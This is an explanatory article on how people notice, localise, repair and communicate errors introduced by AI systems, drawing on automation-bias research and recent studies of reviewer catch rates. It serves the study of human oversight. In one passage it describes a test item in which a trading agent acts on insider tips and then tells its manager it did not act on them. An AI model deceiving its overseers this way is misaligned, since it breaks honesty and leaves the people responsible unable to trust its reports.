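# Failure to recover from error in human-AI work

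## What it takes to recover from an error

Organisations that use AI systems to draft documents, advise on decisions or carry out tasks mostly rely on people to catch and fix the systems' mistakes. An AI-introduced error is a mistake that enters work through an AI system's output or action, whether or not a person approved it. Recovery covers everything from noticing such an error to removing its effects and preventing its return. Psychologists and engineers were studying recovery decades before chat assistants existed, mostly in cockpits, control rooms and offices. Their findings explain much of what goes wrong when the work comes from an AI.

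An invented case shows what recovery involves. A city transport office asks a chat assistant for a briefing on bus use. The assistant compares this year's passenger numbers with those of 2021 instead of last year's, so the briefing reports growth of 12% when the true figure is 2%. A manager reads it, finds it clear and approves it. Three weeks later a depot planner remarks that the buses look no fuller than before. This is the noticing stage, when somebody realises that something is wrong but doesn't yet know what. Localisation follows when a colleague works back through the briefing and finds the wrong year. Repair means correcting the figure, as well as the chart and the proposal for new routes that were based on it. By then the finance department has put 12% into its budget and a local newspaper has printed it, so the office must also send the correction to everyone who relied on the wrong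 figure. Learning is whatever the office changes afterwards, such as having a second person recompute headline numbers from the source data.

Psychologists have long distinguished detecting an error from identifying it. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, report that Zapf and Reason defined detection as "the realization that an error has occurred", whether or not the person knows its nature or cause. Sellen and Norman placed identification between detection and recovery, since people can detect an error without identifying it and identify it without managing to undo it. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, measures detection, localisation and repair separately for the same reason. Shared work also requires telling others about the error. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin (2026), in *Designing for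 Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that whoever detects an error may be neither the one who caused it nor the one who can fix it.

### How people notice errors

*The detection of errors*, a chapter of James Reason's 1990 book *Human Error*, starts from the premise that no aid to memory or decision-making will ever eliminate errors, so people in dangerous work need better ways to limit the consequences. Reason distinguishes slips, lapses and mistakes. In a slip, the plan is fine but the person carries it out wrongly, for example by absent-mindedly pouring milk into a coffee machine's water tank. Forgetting that the coffee is ready is a lapse. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong, and the person carries it out as intended.

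People find errors mainly by noticing a mismatch, so they catch slips more easily than mistakes. A slip differs from what the person meant to do, but a mistake fits what they had in mind, so it stays hidden until the result looks odd or somebody else speaks up. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) describes an experiment in which Allwood had 16 people think aloud while solving two statistical problems. They caught 87% of their errors of execution but only 52% of their errors of method.

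People discover their everyday errors through several kinds of signal. Sellen (1994), in *Detection of Everyday Errors*, sorted nearly 600 slips and mistakes from a diary study by what revealed them. According to Alexander, 75 people kept the diaries. People noticed 39.5% of the errors from an unexpected result and 11.2% from the feel or sight of the action itself. In 7.6% of cases the person could not continue, as when a wrong key will not open a door, and in 15.6% another person had to step in. The remaining quarter were lapses, which people noticed when something reminded them.

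A diary can record only the errors that its keeper found out about. In a 1962 hospital study, which Alexander also recounts, an observer watched nine nurses give medication and counted 93 errors, none of which the nurses had noticed. A missed dose has no effect that a nurse can see at the time, and staff attribute later complications to the illness. Error detection seems far better in office computing. In *Error-Detection, Task Characteristics, and Some Consequences for Software-Design*, Zapf (1994) found that users in a field study detected 96.5% of their errors, though complex tasks made detection harder. The computer helped with at most 22% of the errors, and half could be detected only by the users, presumably because nobody else knew what they had meant to do.

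For mistakes in particular, a second person can often correct what the first cannot. The review *Behind Human Error* (1994) found that in real and simulated nuclear emergencies, corrections to a wrong reading of the plant's state came mainly from crew members who brought a fresh point of view. In Alexander's study of 245 aviation incident reports, air traffic controllers caught 53% of the errors for which the reports identified who caught them, and the pilot who had erred caught 24%. Pilots seldom report a slip that they fix within seconds, so the 24% figure understates how often they correct themselves.

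Anyone who reviews an AI's work is in the position of that second person, which should be an advantage, but several things weaken it. The crew member in the control room had instruments to look at, while the reviewer of a briefing may have only the briefing. The reviewer never formed the intention behind each step, so no step feels wrong in the way a slip does. An unexpected result can still reveal an error, but only to someone who expected a particular result, and people often ask an AI because they do not know the answer. The transport manager, for example, had no growth figure in mind to compare with the 12%. Blavier and colleagues also report that outsiders do best when they know the field and are present as the error happens, but reviewers of AI output often arrive later. Stein argues in an opinion essay, *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, that fluent output leaves a reader with no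 sense that anything needs review. Most of this paragraph is inference from older research on other machines.

The limited direct evidence points the same way. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had people check the recorded steps of AI agents, systems that take a series of actions towards a goal. The participants missed small errors with large effects. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. People still notice things that agents overlook. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports three experiments in which a human and several AI agents ran X-ray measurements. Two or more participants were involved in 59–68% of corrections. The agents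 often diagnosed problems through code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. Yet the human detected only 12–26% of the errors made by one group of agents.

### Automation bias and Bainbridge's argument

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of checking and judging for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it.

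Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, measured both. Eighty students worked through simulated flights, keeping a target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for 6 and a wrong one for 6 more. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges never did. Even so, they missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for students who never had the aid. They followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong prompts, and only one student followed none. Too much faith in the aid does not explain these errors, because the students guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

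*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) identifies two causes of commission errors besides failure to look at the evidence. Some people find the contrary evidence and discount it, while others call up the right reading on the screen but do not take it in. In earlier experiments from the same research group, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong automated diagnosis, and most of those had not checked it fully. Requiring reviewers to open the source document therefore addresses the most common cause but not the other two.

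The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why such failures should get worse as machines improve. She considered industrial plants in which a computer runs the process and a person stands by for emergencies. Skills decay without practice, so an expert operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge that people rarely use becomes hard to recall. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an emergency allows no such time. Yet emergencies call for more skill than normal running, because they usually mean that something unusual has gone wrong.

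According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She ends with the irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

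Bainbridge argues from experience of process control and reports no new experiment. The laboratory evidence is mixed. A review by the research organisation MITRE describes experiments by Kessel and Wickens in which operators who passively monitored a system were generally slower to detect a failure and recover from it than operators who were controlling it, but the review also covers studies that favoured automatic control. Applying Bainbridge's argument to AI assistants requires a further inference, though a small one. For example, a manager who has not compiled passenger figures for two years would have difficulty noticing a wrong figure, and more difficulty recalculating it before a deadline.

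### The chain from error to correction

A simple formula shows how losses at each stage add up. Suppose AI systems introduce E errors into an organisation's work. Let d be the probability that someone notices an error; l the probability that, having noticed it, people locate its source; r the probability that, having located it, they repair it; and c the probability that the correction then reaches those who relied on the error. An error loses its effects only if all four steps succeed, so the expected number that keep their effects is

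E(1 − d·l·r·c).

With 500 errors and illustrative values of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, the product is 0.4536 and about 273 errors keep their effects.

| Stage | Probability of success | Errors that pass the stage | Errors lost at the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0.8 | 400 | 100 |
| Localisation | 0.9 | 360 | 40 |
| Repair | 0.9 | 324 | 36 |
| Carrying the correction | 0.7 | 227 | 97 |

More than half of the errors in this example survive, even though no single stage looks alarming. If every error were noticed, 217 would still survive. With perfect communication instead, and noticing still at 0.8, 176 would survive. An organisation that puts all its resources into better review can therefore gain less than one that keeps a list of who received which document. The formula has no term for learning because learning affects the next round, by reducing E or improving the chance of success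 at one of the steps.

The probabilities are conditional, and d is easy to get wrong. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin give a simplified example in which a task and its recovery each fail 5% of the time, for a combined failure rate of 0.25%. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) likewise multiplies the miss rates of a person and an AI: a person who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 60% of the time would together miss only 8% of hazards. These calculations hold if the person's miss rate comes from cases in which the AI has already failed, but they mislead if it comes from people working alone. Skitka's students without an aid missed 3% of the six critical events. Students with the aid missed 41% of them, because the missing prompt had changed how they watched.

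The formula also leaves out time. A correction after a year counts the same as one after a minute, although harm can accumulate in between. *Behind Human Error* uses the term "recovery interval" for the period in which people can still reverse an error's effects before consequences follow. A long interval helps only if the error is visible during it. Some actions, such as an irreversible payment, allow no interval, and then people can only contain the damage.

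Errors can affect one another, and some matter more than others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists cases in which one error influences several later ones, and cases in which restoring a system does not undo the consequences outside it. Repairs can also introduce new errors. A colleague who corrects the year in a briefing may paste in the wrong column, and a suspicious reviewer may change a figure that was right.

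### Why a more accurate system can leave more of its errors in place

An AI's error rate and the rate at which people fail to recover from its errors can move in opposite directions. In Skitka's study, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 without it. But the students with the aid left about 6.4 of its 12 failures uncorrected.

Suppose a new model reduces the 500 errors in the earlier example to 400, and reviewers, who now see fewer errors, become less attentive and notice only half of them. If the other values stay the same, the share of errors whose effects remain rises from 55% to 72%, and the number of such errors rises from 273 to 287. A larger improvement in accuracy would outweigh the same loss of attention. If the new model made only 250 errors, the share would still be 72%, but the effects of only about 179 errors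 would remain, fewer than the original 273.

How far attention falls as accuracy rises is less certain, because Skitka compared an aid only with no aid, not with a more accurate one. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) offers two indirect reasons to expect a fall. Human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, and an analysis by Bastani and Cachon shows that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as an AI becomes more accurate. E depends on how much work the AI does as well as on how often it errs. In an example from the same paper, AI-assisted development triples the applications that reach a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

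## How often people catch an AI's mistakes

The catch rate is how often a person reaches the right answer when the AI's answer is wrong. Students who used an automated aid in Skitka's study had a catch rate of only about 47%, even though their overall score was good.

### Why overall accuracy hides the catch rate

Suppose an AI is right in a proportion p of cases. Let q₁ be people's accuracy where the AI is right, and q₀ their accuracy where it is wrong, which is the catch rate. Their overall accuracy is then

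p·q₁ + (1 − p)·q₀.

The formula multiplies the catch rate by 1 − p, so the more accurate the AI is, the less a change in the catch rate affects overall accuracy. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a drop in the catch rate from 37% to zero lowers overall accuracy by less than two percentage points. A two-point improvement in accuracy on the cases the AI gets right would offset that loss.

A person can have a high catch rate without good judgement. Someone who rejects every suggestion on yes-or-no questions catches all the AI's errors but also turns all its right answers into wrong ones. A useful evaluation therefore reports q₁ as well as q₀.

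The catch rate measures noticing, locating and correcting an error together, so a reviewer who realises that a figure is wrong but replaces it with another wrong figure has not caught the error. The rate also depends on the kind of question, because random guessing would catch half of all errors on yes-or-no questions. The most informative comparison is therefore with similar people who answer the same questions without seeing the AI's output. Their catch rate is the share of the questions the AI got wrong that they answer correctly.

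### Assistance that lowers the catch rate

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters decided, for example, whether an assistant's last message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a task, or which statements about a culture were true. At least three people rated each item in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's answer.

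Some raters worked alone, and others had one of two forms of AI assistance. With "Top-N", Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. Raters saw these in random order and without the model's confidence, so that they would be less likely to simply accept its top choice. With "iterative subtask delegation", Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, answered those where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater.

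Sonnet on its own was right on 65.3% of the items, so it was wrong on about 1,373. Unassisted groups got 36.7% of those right, which makes about 504 useful corrections. With Top-N the catch rate was 20.6%, or about 283 corrections, a loss of 221. Where Sonnet was right, the groups' accuracy rose by 7.3 points, which adds about 189 right answers. The gains and losses nearly cancel, and overall accuracy moves only from 62.5% to 61.7%. The same arithmetic for both forms of assistance looks like this:

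| | Top-N, compared with Sonnet | Subtasks, compared with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Items the model got wrong | 1,373 | 1,448 |
| Catch rate without assistance | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Catch rate with assistance | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Useful corrections lost | 221 | 209 |
| Items the model got right | 2,584 | 2,509 |
| Rise in accuracy on those items | 7.3 points | 11.5 points |
| Right answers gained | 189 | 289 |
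| Overall accuracy, before and after | 62.5%, 61.7% | 62.5%, 64.5% |

The Gemini column is more worrying because an organisation that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the assistance had improved its oversight. Overall accuracy rose by two points, but reviewers corrected about two-fifths fewer of the model's errors.

Some of the mistakes people no longer caught concerned safety. Accuracy on detailed plans that a robot should have refused as unsafe fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Top-N and to 84.9% with subtasks. When Shi and colleagues scored raters individually and gave each dataset equal weight, the catch rate still fell, by 12.6 points with Top-N and 10.8 with subtasks, so the fall is not an artefact of combining three people's votes.

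Showing raters the right answer did little to help. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception dataset and 16% on a dataset about which of two replies a user preferred. When questions were split into subtasks, people were supposed to answer the uncertain ones, but on the cultural questions Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks. Raters spent most of their effort there reviewing the model's work.

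For example, in one item a trading agent bought shares after repeated insider tips, then disclosed the tips in its report to its manager while denying that it had acted on them directly. The reference answer was that the report was not deceptive, and all three unassisted raters agreed. Top-N assistance showed raters a candidate answer for each side, with reasons. All three raters who saw the candidates judged the report deceptive, which was the model's preferred answer, although they did not know which one it preferred. As a group, they were less confident than the raters who had worked alone.

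Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record showing that assignment was random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also tested each form of assistance with only one model, so they can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

"Wrong" here refers to the answer the model gave by itself in a separate run, which was not always the advice that raters saw. On one question about a Danish film director, Gemini's own verdict was correct, but the raters saw only its subquestions, each of which started from a different pre-filled fact and led to a different wrong director. In two datasets, the standalone models could search the web and the assistants could not. On one of these, a set of factual questions, Top-N reduced accuracy by 26.3 points, probably in part because the advice was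 worse than the standalone model's answers. The catch rates in the table are therefore better estimates of how far people's errors came to overlap with the model's than of the share of bad advice that people resisted.

The model's error rate of about one in three doesn't reflect ordinary use either, because Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that models often failed.

### Corrections that nobody knows when to use

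The lost corrections matter because people and models tend to fail on different items, so a less accurate reviewer can be more useful than a more accurate one. Unassisted groups were less accurate overall than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. On household tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, the groups rightly refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that the groups accepted.

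An obvious response is to have people answer without the AI, then choose between their answer and the AI's. Always choosing correctly when either was right would give 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried several selection rules on each of 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing. Even using whichever rule turned out best for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

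These rules fail partly because a model can be consistently wrong. One rule measures confidence by asking the model the same question five times. On the unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 items that people had got right, so the rule kept Sonnet's answer. Across the safety and deception datasets, this rule and two versions of a rule that sorted questions by content all missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections.

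### Errors in plain view

Many of those items were hard. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested errors that a careful reader would be unlikely to miss. They randomly assigned 1,339 Greek teachers to versions of a marking task. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list of which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 from either "a colleague" or "an algorithm". In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the work deserved an 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so it deserved a 2. The teachers then entered their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the deserved one.

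When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points away from the deserved mark if they thought a colleague had suggested it, and 1.59 points away if they thought an AI had. That is a difference of 0.20 points, or 14%. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from an estimate of 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which adjusts for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county. When the suggestion was too lenient, labelling it as an AI's rather than a colleague's made no significant difference, but the interval, from −0.63 to 0.41, is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A test that combined the harsh and lenient suggestions did find that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

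The label accounts for a small part of the teachers' errors. The suggested mark was three points off, and teachers' final marks were still off by between 1.4 and 1.9 points on average, even with the answer list in front of them and whichever source they believed the suggestion came from. Their final marks were further off when the suggested mark was too lenient than when it was too harsh. Every teacher saw a suggested mark, so the experiment cannot show how much better they would have done without one.

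In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou argues that harshness earns an AI more deference because people read strictness as competence. Teachers' ratings of the grader's ability account statistically for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. But teachers gave these ratings after marking, and they may have been justifying what they had just done. Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated the human grader's ability above the AI's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the AI label raising their opinion of the grader. The evidence for the difference in behaviour is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation, because the difference comes from random assignment.

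In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to compare figures that an AI had supposedly extracted with tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers controlled the AI's suggestions, so they knew which were wrong. Participants could accept or flag each figure, and could always see the evidence. Some, chosen at random, also had to enter the right value whenever they flagged an error. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than people who only had to flag. Organisations that ask reviewers to explain or fix everything they reject may therefore catch fewer errors.

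According to the journal version of *Bias in the Loop*, performance did not meaningfully depend on whether people were offered a bonus for accuracy, or on whether the AI's first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. Starting with three wrong figures apparently made little difference, even though it gave people good reason to suspect the rest.

The best predictor of performance was people's existing attitude to AI, which Beck and colleagues had measured a week earlier in a seemingly unrelated survey. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, so they were not simply rejecting everything. Attitude was the one factor the researchers could not assign at random, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

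Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that distrust did not make the Greek teachers more vigilant. This seems to contradict the American study, but she compared two labels within a group that was wary of AI on average, while the American study compared people with one another. Among the teachers, too, those who thought more highly of the grader left larger errors in place. Doubting AI in general probably helps somewhat, but a person may still defer to it in a particular case.

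### When bad advice overrides good judgement

The results so far give little evidence about what happens to people who could easily have handled the case alone. Joint Activity Testing addresses that question by giving people cases on which the AI does well, moderately or badly, and reporting the results for each group separately. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes its use with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses, who reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant rating concern higher for patients who were heading for an emergency and lower for the others.

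Participants saw some cases without AI and others with a predicted percentage risk, highlighted vital signs, or both. They performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Performance was measured by how well participants separated emergencies from other patients, so a fall of 100% would mean that they no longer separated them at all, and a larger fall would mean that they worried more about the patients who were not emergencies. Adding highlights to the prediction changed little, and highlights alone had an effect similar to the prediction's but weaker.

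The algorithm did worst on cases that the nurses found easy without it, so they had the knowledge to correct it, but its misleading predictions still changed their assessments. Follow-up analyses suggested that the nurses did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, and that they had not become lazy or consciously handed over the decision. The worst figures come from the extremes of a set of only ten cases, and nearly all the participants were students, so the figures show how badly performance can fail but are weak evidence of how often it fails in a working hospital. Dane Morey, who led the research, concludes in Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* that, since no algorithm is perfect, the people and the AI together must be able to cope when it performs badly.

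### Experts who give the AI too little weight

Radiologists in one experiment seem to have made the opposite mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays, with and without predictions from an image classifier. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists, and by that standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average.

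To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner. Such a reasoner expresses a belief as odds, and multiplies the odds by a factor for each new piece of independent evidence. In logarithms the multiplication becomes a sum:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (AI's evidence) + d × (own log odds before).

An ideal reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's prediction (b) and their own reading (d). The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading. If the initial estimate is a 20% chance of disease and the AI's prediction should multiply the odds by nine, the ideal reasoner would raise the estimate to 69%, while a radiologist with the estimated weights would raise it only to 34%. The paper calls this automation neglect.

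The AI's predictions made radiologists less accurate when the AI was uncertain or when the radiologists had been confident that nothing was wrong. Giving good evidence too little weight cannot by itself explain this, because it only wastes some of the evidence's value. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to double counting. The radiologist and the AI examine the same X-ray, so the AI's prediction about a faint shadow may add nothing the radiologist has not already considered, but radiologists treated it as independent evidence. The resulting losses in accuracy cancelled out the gains from cases in which the AI confidently ruled a condition out. The researchers conclude that unless people can unlearn such mistakes, it is usually best to have either the radiologist or the AI assess a case alone, and rarely best to show the radiologist the AI's prediction.

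Danish family doctors behaved similarly. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 of them written cases of possible urinary tract infection, then a test result randomly drawn from either an AI or the familiar dipstick test. The two were equally accurate, but the doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI. About a third largely ignored it. Those who used it also double-counted evidence when they saw the AI's result beside another that added no new information.

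### What produces deference and what produces neglect

These studies disagree partly because they use different comparisons. Goulas and colleagues compare the AI with a colleague, and Huang and colleagues compare it with an established test. Both results could hold for the same person, who might trust an AI more than a colleague's mark but less than a laboratory test. Agarwal and colleagues compare radiologists with an ideal reasoner, which is a much higher standard.

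People who neglect an AI's evidence, in the sense of giving it too little weight, can still fail to catch its mistakes. Suppose a radiologist correctly thinks that disease is more likely than not, at 60%, and the AI wrongly provides evidence that favours no disease by nine to one. With the weights estimated in the experiment, the radiologist drops to 45% and abandons the right answer, even though they gave the AI's evidence barely a quarter of the weight it would normally deserve. A colleague who started at 90% would drop only to 80% and keep the right answer. These figures are illustrative, because the experiment measured weights and did not report how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. But they show why people who are unsure of their own answer are the most likely to give up a correct one, even if they are sceptical of the AI.

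On this account, deference should be strongest where people have little evidence of their own and accepting the AI's answer has no downside for them. The online raters who judged deception fit that description, as do people who must type a correction to disagree. Neglect should be more common among professionals who have trained judgement and a familiar alternative, like the radiologists and the Danish doctors. The account fits the teachers less well, because the list of correct answers gave them all the evidence they needed.

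The form of the advice may matter too. Teachers and online raters saw finished answers that they could leave unchanged, whereas radiologists saw a probability and had to enter their own. But the nursing students also saw a percentage and gave their own rating, and they followed the AI closely. Asking people to commit to a view first may also matter, since the Danish doctors did so before they saw any result. But in the radiology experiment, some participants read each X-ray alone first while others saw the prediction from the start, and there was no sign that the order affected diagnostic quality. No experiment described here varied expertise, the form of the advice and the effort of disagreeing together. For now, the effect of making corrections laborious has the best support, because Beck and colleagues assigned that condition at random.

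### What expertise protects against

Experts are most useful where they have information that the AI lacks. The classifier in the radiology experiment was given only the X-ray, while radiologists normally also have the patient's history and test results. Access to these brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. A persistent cough, for example, can decide whether a shadow suggests pneumonia or cancer. Useful knowledge need not be professional, since the raters who refused unsafe household tasks were members of the public who presumably knew what happens in a kitchen.

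Skill at a task offers limited protection against an AI's mistakes. The nursing participants could tell the easy cases apart until they saw a misleading prediction. The Greek teachers had taught for about 20 years on average, and the effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with experience. Later work that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that neither radiologists' experience nor their accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would benefit from its predictions. About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI.

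Familiarity with technology may even be a disadvantage. In the marking experiment, the AI label increased the remaining error on harsh marks by 0.49 points among teachers who rated their technological skills highly, and by 0.46 among those under 51. Goulas and colleagues found no clear effect among older teachers or those less confident with technology. The confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap, so the contrast is suggestive at most. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) reports a consistent result, that participants who followed biased advice more also tended to trust AI in health care more (correlation 0.35).

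Refusing to use the AI isn't a sign of greater skill either. The Danish doctors who largely ignored it used less technology in their clinics, but they practiced and prescribed much like their colleagues. A doctor who ignores the AI avoids its mistakes but also loses the benefit of what it gets right.

Knowing one's own accuracy does seem to help. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Martin, which found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their accuracy gained more from the AI. That makes sense, because deciding whether to overrule a second opinion requires some idea of how often one's own is right.

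## Why checking is skipped or cut short, and what restores it

Before people can overrule an AI's answer, they have to decide whether to check it. Verification means checking an AI's output against evidence that does not come from that output, such as a source document or a fresh calculation. It takes time that people hoped the AI would save, and it usually finds nothing wrong.

### What a check is worth

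Suppose a check takes c minutes and exposes a share d of the errors it meets. If a proportion e of outputs contain an error, and an error that gets through costs L minutes to put right later, the check pays for itself when

e·d·L > c.

Suppose the transport manager needs 10 minutes to recompute a briefing's headline figure, and that doing so exposes 80% of errors. If one briefing in ten contains an error and each missed error takes five hours to clear up, checking saves an average of 24 minutes of clearing up. If only one in fifty contains an error, checking saves less than five minutes, so skipping it makes sense. If other departments do two-thirds of the clearing up, checking saves the manager only 8 minutes in the first case, so the manager has a reason to skip it even though it would save the organisation time overall.

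Checkers also have no clear signal that they have checked enough. Suppose the briefing has a 10% chance of containing an error. If a check that exposes 80% of errors finds none, that chance falls to about 2%. If the check exposes only 10% of errors, the chance falls only to about 9%. The two checks can feel the same to the person doing them, because both end with nothing found.

People who use AI describe a similar trade-off. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they checked rarely or never. Those who didn't check said the task was unimportant, they had come to trust the AI, or checking defeated the purpose. "I'm using AI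 to be quick and that's an extra step," one wrote. These answers are self-reported, and some people may overstate how much they check when asked about it.

About 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this rule fails when the errors are hard to spot. Some checks also aren't verification in the sense used here. In an experiment described in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people could fact-check a chatbot's answers on the web, but those who trusted the chatbot most tended to ask it to confirm its own answers instead. Opening more outside pages did not predict greater accuracy, apparently because people read those pages with the chatbot's answer already in mind.

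A warning can persuade people that errors are likely, but it doesn't make checking quicker. Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for such tasks under a time limit. According to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, the warning made students significantly more likely to verify the summaries but had no significant effect on whether they verified the mathematics, which they seldom did. Some said they already trusted ChatGPT's mathematics, and some said the time limit had led them to check less.

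Making reviewers answerable for errors should matter too, because they then bear some of the loss. Le and Kunz (2026) tested this with service tasks in *When humans stop thinking*. In their first experiment, 200 online participants approved or rejected four AI-written social media posts for a clothing shop. Two posts contradicted the client's instructions, for instance by saying the shop was open around the clock. Some participants had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, while others had to do only basic checks. Those who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency, which Le and Kunz define as intentionally neglecting to validate AI output. Each extra point of complacency multiplied the odds of accepting a false post by about 1.75 for one post and 1.6 for the other, but made no clear difference to whether participants accepted the accurate posts.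 A second experiment, in which 160 retail workers reviewed a customer report containing an invented finding, gave a similar result.

This is weaker evidence for the effect of accountability than it seems. The analysis relates complacency to how accountable people felt, not to their randomly assigned group, so careful people may both feel more accountable and check more. Le and Kunz also report that complacency led to fewer errors when people had to answer for results than when they had to answer for following a procedure. That fits the calculation above, since people can follow a procedure to the letter without exposing anything.

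### Where checks stop short

Most people in the closest study of checking did check, but many of their checks could not have found the error. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with some knowledge of the programming language Python six short tasks each, which they completed with an AI coding agent. On two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the built-in tests did not reveal. Participants knew that these tests covered only basic functions. They fixed the hidden defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a recorded outcome, a catch rate of 39%. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

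| Step reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The most common failure was to check the work without checking anything relevant to the defect. On 23 tasks, people only reran the supplied example, asked the agent to check its own work, or did something similar. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the example nor running a sensible test with a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five cases, people produced evidence that exposed a defect but did not realize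 what it meant.

Participants rated their confidence at least 4 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, so an organisation learns little by asking reviewers whether they are sure. Time spent on the task was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

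Some people also have doubts but don't act on them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people worked with a chatbot whose answers contained planted, plausible falsehoods. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and did not read the task properly, and they sometimes hesitated over a false statement before accepting it.

Halfway through the coding study, participants saw how well their first three solutions had done. They fixed 51% of hidden defects in the second half, compared with 28% in the first. They checked as often as before, but more of their checks were relevant, and they interpreted the results better. Every participant received this feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain. Several participants said the tasks felt unimportant, and people may check more carefully when a mistake would have consequences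 for them.

### Why rarer errors weaken vigilance

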